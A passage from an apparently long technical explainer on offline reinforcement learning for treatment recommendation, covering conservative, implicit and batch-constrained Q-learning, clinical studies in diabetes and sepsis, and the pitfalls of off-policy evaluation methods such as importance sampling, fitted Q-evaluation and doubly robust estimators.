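The second term is the ordinary Q-learning error. In the first term, the sum runs over all treatments, and its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. Minimizing the first term therefore lowers the values of the treatments currently valued highest and raises the value of the treatment the clinician gave. If the clinician gave the highest-valued treatment, the two effects largely cancel.

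The effect is easiest to calculate in a simplified version with a table and a single decision. If a policy always gives a treatment that clinicians gave a share p of the time, the algorithm lowers its estimated value by

α (1/p − 1)

In the state with 100 patients, the penalty is α for the usual treatment and 19α for a rare one. Suppose one rare treatment has, by luck, an estimate of 100, and the usual treatment has an estimate of 60. At α = 1 the penalized values are 81 and 59, so the learner still picks the rare treatment. At α = 3 they are 43 and 57, so it picks the usual one. The learner switches at an α of about 2.2. If the rewards were ±1 instead of ±100, it would switch at about 0.02, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards.

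Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is very likely no higher than its true value, apart from errors from approximating Q with a network, which they treat separately. The required α shrinks as the amount of data grows. The guarantee covers only the value estimate, so the policy can still be worse than the clinicians'.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning never asks for the value of a treatment that isn't in the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), who proposed it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a number V(s) that lies between the average value of the recorded treatments and the value of the best one. To find V, the algorithm minimizes

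w × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]²

over recorded treatments, where the weight w is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning.) At τ = 0.5 both sides count equally, and V is the average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded treatment.

Suppose clinicians gave one treatment, with a value of 50, to 90% of the patients in a state and another, with a value of 80, to the remaining 10%. V is then 53 at τ = 0.5, 65 at τ = 0.9 and 77.5 at τ = 0.99. If only 1% had received the better treatment, V at τ = 0.9 would be 52.5, so a very rare treatment has little influence on V unless τ is very close to 1.

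The algorithm then fits Q to the target r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. Some patients do well by chance, and if the uneven weights applied directly to outcomes, a lucky recovery would look like evidence of a good treatment. Q instead averages over the outcomes of each treatment, and the uneven weights apply only to differences between treatments. With only five patients, though, the average can still be high by chance.

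The algorithm learns a policy by imitating the recorded treatments, weighting each by exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]) so that treatments with above-average values count more. At β = 0, this is plain imitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve on the data "without explicitly maximizing over unsupported actions".

Unlike plain imitation, all these methods can combine parts of different trajectories. One patient may have had the best early treatment and another the best later treatment, and the methods can use the Bellman equation to join the two even if no patient received both. Kostrikov and colleagues found that simpler methods, which only estimate the value of the existing policy and then improve on it once, did very poorly in mazes that required such combinations.

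### Imitation as the baseline to beat

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the clinician's treatment from the patient's state, then recommends the most likely treatment. It ignores rewards, but it can still outperform the clinicians it copies because choosing the most common treatment leaves out occasional mistakes. Researchers therefore need to compare a learned policy with behavioural cloning as well as with the clinicians' policy. If it outperforms only the clinicians' policy, the gain may not come from learning from outcomes.

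Behavioural cloning is often a hard baseline to beat. In the 2018 robot experiments, it did best when the data came from an expert. When 30% of the expert's actions were random and the rest were noisy, it did poorly, and batch-constrained Q-learning did much better. Kumar and colleagues report that conservative Q-learning was the only method that beat behavioural cloning on several datasets collected from people. Learning from outcomes therefore seems most useful when the data contain many mistakes and also examples of what to do instead.

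Each remedy has a setting that moves the policy between imitation and something close to ordinary Q-learning:

| Method | Close to imitation | Close to ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping rare treatments | High minimum count | No minimum |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | τ near 1 | τ = 0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Large α | α = 0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | β = 0 | τ near 1 and large β, but only for recorded treatments |

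In a game, researchers can choose the setting by playing with each one. With patient records, they usually choose the setting with the highest estimated value, which can again be high by chance. Working with clinicians to fix a minimum number of patients per recommendation in advance is cruder but avoids this problem.

### Diabetes and the habit of changing nothing

Three clinical studies have applied these methods to real patient records. The gains they report are all retrospective estimates, and none compares its policy with behavioural cloning.

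Copying clinicians is a poor goal if they often undertreat patients. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, using records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the policy chose among 13 options, such as keeping the current doses, raising them or starting a particular class of drug. The reward was +1 if long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) was 7% or lower at the next visit, −2 for dangerously low blood sugar and −4 for complications or death.

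Clinicians most often left treatment unchanged, doing so at 64% of visits, and made the rarest choice at 0.01%. When HbA1c was above target, they left treatment unchanged at 51% of visits. This may reflect short consultations or lack of expertise, but some patients probably had good reasons for not wanting more drugs.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated value (± standard deviation over three runs) | Intensified treatment when HbA1c was above 7% |
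|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | −6.7 ± 3.5 | 40% |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 1.5% | −3.1 ± 1.6 | 98% |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 63% | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 38% |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 51% | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 58% |
| Conservative, with rebalanced records | 41% | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 76% |

Ordinary deep Q-learning almost never agreed with the clinicians, even though they chose the same option in nearly two-thirds of their decisions. It also broke safety rules more often than conservative Q-learning did. For example, it followed the rule against starting metformin in patients with severely reduced kidney function 90% of the time, compared with over 99% for conservative Q-learning at α = 1. This is good evidence that the conservative penalty keeps recommendations closer to accepted practice.

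The evidence for better outcomes is weaker. Nambiar and colleagues estimated outcomes with importance sampling, which relies on patients whose recorded treatment matched the policy's recommendation. Ordinary deep Q-learning matched the recorded treatment only 1.5% of the time, so its estimated value of −3.1 is weak evidence of how well it would perform. The intensification rate can't replace this estimate, because a policy that always added a drug would score 100% whether or not patients benefited.

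Rebalancing samples the records so that each treatment appears equally often in training. It was meant to stop the algorithm from penalizing good but unusual treatments, but it multiplied the rarest treatment's share by as much as 776. That treatment accounted for roughly 130 visits. Copying them adds no information about how patients respond, but it makes the algorithm treat a few patients as if they were tens of thousands, which weakens the protection against lucky results. Lowering α to 0.1 gave nearly the same estimated value and is easier to justify.

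Nambiar and colleagues also forced each policy to choose the best treatment that their safety rules allowed. The estimated value of the rebalanced policy then fell from 5.7 to 4.7 (±1.7), while the value at α = 0.1 stayed at 5.5.

They repeated the comparison on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, where the treatment counts were less uneven. The most common of the 25 options made up 27% of treatments and the rarest 1.9%. With rewards of ±1, the clinicians scored 0.095, conservative Q-learning 0.175 at α = 1 and 0.203 at α = 0.1, and the rebalanced version 0.210. The last three scores differ by less than the variation between runs. Without heavy discounting, the clinicians' score would imply that about 45% of patients died, which is far too high for this database, so the scores may rank the policies but don't predict survival.

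### Steroids in sepsis

Glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that dampen inflammation, helped some patients with sepsis in some trials but made no difference in other trials. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose among ten daily dose levels during the first week of intensive care. They trained the policy on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it, unchanged, on 372 patients from eICU.

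The policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day, it recommended them for 55% of MIMIC-IV patients and 22% of eICU patients, while clinicians gave them to 63% and 47%. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated a value of 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the clinicians on MIMIC-IV, and 1.82 and 1.71 on eICU. The confidence intervals did not overlap in either database.

These values are too high to believe. The final reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, so the clinicians' average should be about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried daily rewards for improvements in organ function and blood sugar, which could add at most 0.15 per day. Even if every patient had received the maximum for seven days, the clinicians' average would be below 1.3. A method whose estimate for the observed treatment is off by at least 0.5 can't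 establish an advantage of 0.1, even if its intervals are narrow.

The selection of patients also favors waiting. The study left out everyone with no record of glucocorticoid treatment, so a patient who died before getting a first dose is not in the data. Every patient in the data who went untreated at first lived long enough to be treated later. This makes early days without steroids look safer than they were, and the policy did delay the first dose in the eICU patients. The study also can't show how patients fare if they never receive steroids, although withholding them entirely is one of the main choices a clinician faces.

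### Guarding the whole course of treatment

A policy that chooses a common treatment at every step can still bring patients into states that are rare in the records. For example, clinicians may often give a litre of fluid to patients with low urine output, but rarely six times in a row. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* by restricting states and treatments together.

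Their method first estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and dose, and marks off a well-covered region, which they call the guardian. It then fits a model that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar records. Finally, it searches for the policy with the highest reward in that model, subject to limits on two kinds of cost:

maximize expected reward, with expected time outside the region ≤ c₁ and expected safety costs ≤ c₂

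The safety costs cover oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. These limits come from medical knowledge, so they apply even where the records contain many examples of unsafe treatment.

The team tested the method on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, with exact doses of fluid and vasopressor and a reward that rises as the SOFA score falls:

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
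|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 4.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with the guardian | 91% | 5.5% |
| Learned in the patient model, safety limits only | Near 0% | Not calculable |
| Learned in the patient model, safety limits and guardian | 55% | 1.4% |

Without the guardian, the policy trained in the patient model chose doses that almost never resembled the clinicians', and its simulated patients ended up in such strange states that the team could not estimate mortality. The guardian clearly prevented this. The fall from 6.3% to 1.4%, which the paper reports as a 78% reduction, is much less certain because it was measured on simulated patients from the same kind of nearest-neighbor model used to train the policy. Any model error that the policy exploited during training could also have improved its test result.

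### Learning what to avoid

Showing that a treatment is dangerous requires evidence mainly about that treatment, whereas showing that it is best requires good estimates for all the alternatives. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi and colleagues, 2021) builds on this difference. Nambiar and colleagues describe it as a method for finding states from which a bad outcome is unavoidable. The more likely a treatment is to lead to such a dead-end, the more strongly a policy can then avoid it, leaving clinicians to choose among the remaining treatments.

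This goal is more modest and suits the data better, but records can't establish that a death was "unavoidable". They can show that patients in some state died under every treatment clinicians tried, but not that an untried treatment would also have failed. If clinicians usually withdraw treatment in that state, the deaths partly reflect their belief that it is hopeless. Chance can also make a state look hopeless. If true mortality is 80%, all patients in a group of ten will die about 11% of the time. An alert that a patient is approaching such a state is therefore easier to defend than a conclusion that nothing more can help.

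### Offering several treatments

When several treatments have nearly the same value, a policy that recommends only one is falsely precise. Tang and colleagues (2020) proposed policies that return a set of near-equal treatments. The clinician then chooses among them and can use information missing from the records, such as the patient's wishes or how the patient looks.

The simplest rule keeps every treatment whose estimated value is within some margin of the highest. In the state with 100 patients, this could exclude the usual treatment, whose estimate is about 60, because a rarely used treatment has an estimate of 100 by chance. Five survivors out of five are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 48%, so the rule has to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

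Liu and colleagues do this with the resampling described earlier, which sorts treatments into accepted, rejected and untried. Resampling fails when every recorded patient given a treatment survived, because any resample of, say, five survivors contains only survivors and so shows no uncertainty. Rarely used treatments therefore need a separate warning.

Their method also rejected 69.9% of the treatments that clinicians actually gave, with a stated confidence of 99%. It seems unlikely that clinicians are clearly wrong that often when differences between fluid strategies are so hard to detect in trials. One reason for the high rejection rate may be the statistical test, which compares two sets of resampled estimates. With enough resamples, even a small difference becomes significant, although the number of patients hasn't changed. Another reason may be that patients who received different doses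 also differed in how sick they were.

### The price of staying close

A policy that rarely departs from the clinicians' choices is easier to evaluate, because the records contain many patients treated as it recommends. It also has less room to improve outcomes. If a policy changes the treatment of one patient in ten, and 20% of those patients now die, saving all of them would lower overall mortality by only two percentage points. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy, which differed from the majority of clinicians in only two of 60 states, had an estimated gain of half a point.

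The results of Yan and colleagues fit the same pattern. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91% but lowered the estimated reduction in mortality from 1.5 points to 0.8. The largest estimated gain came from the policy that agreed with clinicians only 55% of the time, and that estimate has the least direct support from real patients. A policy with a small estimated gain based on many matching patients is a better candidate for a first trial than one with a very large estimated gain based on few matching patients.

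Staying close to the data does not remove confounding. In the earlier example of a state that mixed mild and severe patients, withholding the drug was the most common choice and appeared to have the better outcome. Every method in this section would therefore recommend withholding it, based on hundreds of patient records, and more patients would die. Behavioural cloning would make the same mistake if it used the same state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that conservative Q-learning "cannot remove treatment-selection bias".

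The guardian has the same limitation, because the 13 features that Yan and colleagues use to describe a patient include oxygen levels, urine output and age, but not blood pressure, which is the main reason for starting a vasopressor. If two patients match on those features but one has a mean blood pressure of 50 and the other 80, the guardian gives a high vasopressor dose the same rating for both, even if clinicians gave that dose only to patients like the first.

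## Estimating how well an untried policy would do

Training produces many candidate policies, one for each combination of random start and α or τ value, and nobody has treated a patient under any of them. Off-policy evaluation uses the existing records to estimate how well each policy would do. Researchers can reweight the recorded patients so that their treatment resembles what the new policy would have given. They can also fit a Q-function for the new policy and average it over patients at the start of their stay, or combine the two methods.

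### Why the learner's own Q-values don't count

The value that a Q-learning algorithm produces for its own policy can be too high, because the algorithm picks treatments whose estimates may be high by luck. In the earlier example, it predicted that everyone would survive, although 20% of patients would die. Evaluating the policy on new patients would remove this error.

In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, the policy had a value of about 70 according to the model it was learned from. If nobody died and stays kept their usual length, the value would be about 50. To reach 70, the average stay would also have to shrink from 13 steps to about seven. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* compared the learner's own value estimates with those from fitted Q-evaluation in about 450 training runs on stroke patients' records, and the learner's estimates were 5 to 131 times higher.

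### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each patient a weight, which is the probability of the patient's treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy:

w = product over all steps of [π(a | s) / b(a | s)]

estimated value = (1/N) × sum of (w × R)

Here π is the new policy, b is the clinicians' policy, R is a patient's total reward and N is the number of patients.

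Suppose clinicians decided once, for each of 100 similar patients, whether to give a vasopressor. They gave it to 20 patients, and 15 of those 20 survived. If the new policy always gives the drug, each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient has a weight of zero. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the policy's estimated value is 5 × (15 × 100 − 5 × 100) / 100 = 50, which corresponds to 75% survival.

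This requires no model of how patients respond to treatment. With enough patients, it gives the right answer if the clinicians' probabilities are correct, clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy recommends, and the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome (see "Telling treatment effects from severity of illness").

The estimate becomes less reliable when a stay has many steps, because each patient's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If a policy always recommends one treatment per state, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight zero. Suppose clinicians gave the recommended treatment half the time at each of 15 steps. The chance of a match at every step is 0.5¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, so 20,000 patients would yield fewer than one full match on average. At 80% agreement per step, the chance is 3.5%, which would yield about 700 full matches.

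With 50% agreement at each step, a single matching patient has a weight of 32,768. If that patient survives, the estimated value is 32,768 × 100 / 20,000, or about 164, although the maximum possible value is 100. If nobody matches, the estimate is zero. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment only 5% of the time at two of the 15 steps, a single matching survivor would produce an estimate of more than 16,000.

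Gottesman and colleagues got similar results from real records. They randomly split their 19,275 sepsis patients into 80% for training and 20% for testing, learned a policy, estimated its value, and repeated this 50 times. The unweighted estimates fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100.

Of the 3,855 patients in a test set, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, which is as close to the clinicians as a policy with one treatment per state can get, matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps. In principle, the weights correct for this skew toward short stays by giving an enormous weight to a patient who matches throughout a long stay, but the data often contain no such patient.

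One refinement weights each reward using only the treatments given up to that point, so later mismatches don't affect that reward's weight. This helps when rewards arrive during treatment, as they can at every visit in diabetes, but not when the only reward is survival at the end.

### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

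estimated value = sum of (w × R) / sum of w

The result is now an average of real outcomes, so it stays within the possible range. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows. The drawback is that poor estimates are harder to notice. With a single matching patient, the unweighted method gives 164 or −164, which is clearly wrong, while the weighted method gives 100 or −100, which is within the possible range. Gottesman and colleagues therefore treat wild unweighted estimates as a warning about the weighted ones too.

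Effective sample size measures how many patients the estimate really depends on:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all patients have equal weights. If ten patients' treatments match the policy, one with a weight of 90 and nine with a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 99² / (90² + 9), or about 1.2. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimated value is about 82 if the heavily weighted patient survives and the other nine die, and about −82 if the outcomes are reversed.

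(Gottesman and colleagues use the term for the number of patients whose weight isn't zero, which would be ten in this example. Readers should check which definition a study uses.)

In the stroke study, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, below the 10% minimum that the study's checklist sets for relying on importance sampling. That cut-off is a rule of thumb, since 10% of 300 patients is far less informative than 10% of 30,000.

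Policies that allow several treatments are easier to evaluate. If a policy chooses with equal probability between two treatments that clinicians gave 50% and 30% of the time, about 700 of the same 20,000 patients with 15 steps have a weight above zero. The effective sample size is about 270, compared with less than one when the policy recommended only the more common of the two treatments.

Researchers often increase the effective sample size by "softening" a policy. They evaluate a version that follows the recommendation with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another treatment at random. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) gives ε = 0.01 as a typical choice. Over 15 steps, 14% of patients would then receive at least one random treatment. At ε = 0.1 the figure is 79%, so getting a larger effective sample size this way means evaluating a rather different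 policy.

A large effective sample size can also be misleading. Suppose there are 800 mild patients and 200 severe ones, each with one decision, and researchers want to evaluate a policy of never giving the drug. Clinicians leave 90% of mild patients untreated but only one in a thousand severe ones, so the records probably contain no untreated severe patients. The estimate then uses only the 720 untreated mild patients, weighted equally, which gives an effective sample size of 720. If 5% of them die, the estimated mortality is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. But if 80% of severe patients would die without the drug, the policy's true mortality is 20%.

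Correct weights average 1 over all patients. The average here is only 0.8 because none of the 200 severe patients received the treatment the new policy would choose. Such a shortfall is a warning sign, but in long stays the average weight is usually too noisy to reveal it.

### The no-drug policy that outscored the clinicians

The AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians, came from weighted importance sampling. Its developers also evaluated a policy of never giving either drug, and a chart in their paper shows that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model.

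Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized this in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, writing that it "does not pass the smell test". They argued that the same flaw had inflated the learned policy's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but has almost no weight in the learned policy's estimate if that policy would have treated the patient differently.

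They also built their own version of the system with one-hour steps, using records from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy leaves out everyone who received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest patients. They wrote that their own policy was very different, since it gave more vasopressor than clinicians did. They objected that the critics had used another model and a small part of the data, and had singled out one patient. They acknowledged that weighted importance sampling and its confidence intervals may be biased.

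The reply is right that the critics' version can't show what the original system would recommend. It also convincingly explains the no-drug score as the same error as in the example with 720 mild patients. But this explanation implies that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the clinicians' policy when applied to these records.

The AI Clinician's own score may also have had this problem, even though it recommended different treatments, because its estimate also depended on patients who received what it recommended. It recommended no vasopressor about 70% of the time, and patients who need little treatment are the easiest to match from beginning to end. In the similar system that Gottesman and colleagues tested, the matching patients did have unusually short stays. Determining whether the AI Clinician's score had this problem would require the effective sample size and the severity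 of illness of the patients with the largest weights.

The critics also overstate part of their argument. Importance sampling ignores patients whose treatment didn't match the learned policy, whether they survived or died, so ignoring them doesn't by itself favor the policy. It biases the estimate in the policy's favor when the ignored patients are sicker and no similar patient was treated as the policy recommends.

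The size of the claimed gain is another reason for doubt. Without discounting, values of 56.9 and 84.5 correspond to mortalities of about 22% and 8%. It would be surprising if changing the doses of two existing treatments prevented nearly two-thirds of deaths, given that trials of restrictive fluid strategies found no significant difference in mortality.

### When the weights are wrong

Nobody knows the clinicians' probabilities, so researchers estimate them by counting treatments in each cluster or by training a model to predict the treatment. Errors matter most when the probability is small. Estimating 49% instead of 50% hardly changes the patient's weight, but estimating 1% instead of 2% doubles it. Three such doublings in one stay make the weight eight times too large.

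Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied a standard remedy to sepsis records from MIMIC-III: they recalibrated the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies better. This pushed more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights larger, so it may increase the variance of the estimates.

Medical statisticians often check weights by looking at covariate balance. After correct weighting, patients who received one sequence of treatments should resemble those who received another in age, blood pressure and every other recorded characteristic. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied this check to the usual sepsis task, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, and found that the weights balanced the patients for only about the first two steps.

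Dividing by the sum of the weights or capping the largest ones made the later steps look balanced, but this was misleading. The balance measure divides the remaining difference between the groups by its standard error, so a very noisy difference can look small. Spear and colleagues conclude that either these studies are at high risk of bias or the existing balance checks don't work over so many steps. Either way, researchers lack evidence that the weights are right.

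### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights. It uses the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which has an average over the policy's own choices where Q-learning has a maximum:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × sum over a′ of [π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)]

The procedure starts with Q = 0 everywhere. For each recorded step, it computes the right-hand side, using the treatment that the new policy would give in the next state. It then fits a regression that predicts these values from the state and the recorded treatment. This regression becomes the new Q, and the procedure repeats. Each round carries the final outcome back by one step, so a stay of 20 steps needs about 20 rounds. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q over patients' first states, using the treatments the policy would give there.

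Like Q-learning, FQE can combine parts of different stays, so it can use patients whose treatment matched the policy at only some steps, not just the one in 32,768 whose treatment matched at every step. But it depends on the Markov assumption and on a regression that fits well, and it must extrapolate wherever the policy recommends a treatment that clinicians never gave to similar patients.

FQE also needs patients who weren't used for training. If all five patients who received a rare treatment survived, running FQE on the same five gives a value of 100 again.

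One good check is to run FQE on the clinicians' policy and compare the estimate with their patients' average outcome, which is already known. The steroid study by Zhang and colleagues would have failed this test, because its estimate for the clinicians was higher than the rewards allowed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because evaluating the clinicians' policy requires little extrapolation. FQE also doesn't reveal errors already in the data, as Frost and colleagues found with binned insulin records.

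### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with the Q-function's prediction and uses weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision, each patient contributes

V̂(s) + w × [r − Q̂(s, a)]

where Q̂ is the fitted Q-function and V̂ is its average over the treatments the new policy would give. For a longer stay, the calculation works backwards from the last step:

D(t) = V̂(s) + ρ × [r + γ × D(t + 1) − Q̂(s, a)]

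where ρ is the ratio π/b for that step alone.

In the example with 100 patients, the 20 who received a vasopressor had an average reward of 50. Suppose the Q-function predicts 40. Each treated patient has a weight of 5, so the average correction is 5 × 20 × (50 − 40) / 100 = 10, and the estimate is 40 + 10 = 50, the correct value. If the Q-function had correctly predicted 50, the average correction would be zero whatever the weights were. The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is right if either the weights or the Q-function is right.

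If the Q-function and the model of the clinicians are both wrong, their errors can multiply. Suppose the Q-function predicts 40 and the model of the clinicians estimates the chance of treatment as 10% when it is really 20%. The weights are then 10, the correction is 20 and the estimate is 60. In a long stay, the correction also involves the products of ratios that make importance sampling unstable.

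Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies: one learned from thousands of patients, the clinicians' own, one that chose treatments at random and one that gave no treatment. Neither a weighted doubly robust estimator nor weighted importance sampling could clearly separate the learned policy from the random one. With the doubly robust estimator, the medians of all four policies were close together, though the learned policy seemed to do best. The middle half of its 50 estimates lay above the clinicians' average, while the estimates for random and no treatment often fell well below it. But this estimator used the over-optimistic model that had valued the learned policy at 70. With weighted importance sampling, which doesn't use that model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and giving no treatment looked best.

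Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, aim to lower variance by replacing the correction term with the difference between the current Q-value and the average of the Q-values up to that step. They report more reliable estimates and a policy that reduces mortality substantially compared with clinicians. But low variance doesn't make an estimate accurate, since an estimator that always returns 50 has no variance. Their derivation shows that the new estimator's expected value differs from the policy's true value, so the reported gain could partly be bias.

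### Choosing among candidate policies

Researchers can measure how well an estimator works only when they know the policy's true value, which requires a simulator. Tang and Wiens used a simple sepsis simulator in which a patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes, and a policy chooses among the eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies that differed in network size, learning rate and length of training. They then estimated each policy's value from a separate set of 10,000 simulated patients, repeated the whole experiment ten times, and compared the estimated ranking with the true one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

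| Method | Rank correlation with true values | Models to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 | A series of Q-functions for each policy |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | One model of the clinicians' policy |
| Learned model of the patient | 0.66 | One model of patients and rewards |
| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 | Both the clinicians' policy and the Q-functions |
| The learner's own Q-values | Below 0.3 | None |

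The doubly robust method did worse than either of the two methods it combines. Choosing a policy by the learner's own Q-values was not much better than choosing one at random.

FQE takes a lot of computation because every policy needs its own series of regressions. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighted importance sampling to pick a shortlist and FQE to rank the shortlisted policies. With a shortlist of 24, they chose a policy about as good as the one they chose by running FQE on all 96, except when they had only about 500 patients for the evaluation.

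This is good evidence for using FQE to rank policies, but the simulated data were unusually favorable. The "clinicians" in the main experiment chose treatments at random, so every kind of patient often received every treatment, and there was no confounding. The measurements had no noise or gaps. When Tang and Wiens switched to near-optimal clinicians, who vary their treatment much less and are closer to real clinicians, policy selection became slightly worse.

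A good ranking also doesn't imply accurate values. The learned patient model gave nearly every policy a value close to zero and still ranked them moderately well. Researchers need accurate values to compare a policy with current care and decide whether it deserves a trial.

Picking the policy with the highest estimate again favors lucky results. If 96 equally good policies had independent estimates with a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 12 points too high on average. Real candidates resemble one another, so the error is usually smaller. The final estimate should still come from a third group of patients who weren't used to train or choose the policy, as it did for the AI Clinician.

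### What happens when simple policies are included

Luo and colleagues tested how much conclusions about sepsis policies depend on the estimator and the reward. They compared ten policies across nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, with five random starts each, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning, one imitated clinicians, and five were deliberately naive.

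The table gives some of their results for a reward based on NEWS2, an early warning score computed from vital signs. The reward deducts up to one point per step depending on the patient's score, and another point if the patient dies, so values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
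| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Weighted importance sampling rates random treatment above the clinicians and above three of the four learned policies. The doubly robust estimates are even less believable, because they put every policy far above the clinicians, even the one that gives everyone maximum doses. The imitation policy copies the clinicians, so it should score about −4.39, but its doubly robust estimate is −0.36.

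A study that reported only the clinicians and deep Q-learning would have shown an improvement from −4.39 to −3.79, and readers would not have known that random treatment scores almost the same as deep Q-learning. Deep Q-learning also rarely chose the treatment that clinicians had given, so its estimate probably depends on very few patients.

The top-ranked method depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning came first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did so with the survival reward. With a reward based on SOFA and lactate, imitation came first more often than any of the learned policies.

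Luo and colleagues see more promise in particular groups of patients. Among those whose risk fell quickly but with large fluctuations, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 with weighted importance sampling and imitation scored −3.01. However, they grouped patients by how their risk changed during the stay, which clinicians can't know when they choose a treatment. With 12 groups, some method is also likely to look good in one of them by chance. Grouping patients by their condition at admission, which Luo and colleagues suggest for later work, would avoid the first problem.

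### What a study should report

Zhao recommends that studies report several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. FQE and weighted importance sampling are a useful pair because they tend to fail for different reasons, FQE because it extrapolates and importance sampling because too few patients were treated as the policy recommends. If they disagree on whether the policy is better than current care, the study has not shown an improvement. Zhao points out that agreement is only a diagnostic, because the estimators share assumptions. For example, both will be wrong in the same direction if the state leaves out the reason for treatment.

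The effective sample size should appear next to every weighted estimate, along with a description of the patients who account for most of the total weight. If these patients had much shorter stays or lower severity scores than the rest, the estimate doesn't apply to the patients for whom the policy matters most.

Researchers usually compute confidence intervals by resampling patients and repeating the estimate. They should refit the clinicians' probabilities or the Q-function each time, because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in those models. But resampling can't add a kind of patient who is missing from the data. In the example with 720 mild patients, the untreated patients in every resample would all be mild, and the interval would stay narrow and wrong.

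The baselines should include the clinicians' actual outcomes, an imitation policy, no treatment and random treatment. The first two test whether the estimator is accurate when the answer is known, and the last two test whether it gives bad policies low scores. If no treatment or random treatment scores as well as the learned policy, the learned policy's score is not evidence of benefit.

Some studies instead use the cruder check described earlier, whether mortality is lowest where the actual and recommended doses match. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the two doses and got the expected U shape for their learned policy, but they also got it for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses are small compared with the largest doses given, so the difference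 mainly reflects how much the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. The AI Clinician's result on this check therefore adds very little support for its policy.

Finally, the test patients should come from hospitals and years not used in training. A random split puts patients treated by the same clinicians under the same protocols in both the training and test sets, which hides differences between hospitals and changes in practice. At a new hospital, researchers have to estimate the clinicians' policy again, since staff there may use vasopressors earlier or give less fluid. If almost no patients there received the treatments the learned policy recommends, researchers should report that they can't determine from the records how it would do at that hospital, even if FQE returns an estimate.

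## Telling treatment effects from severity of illness

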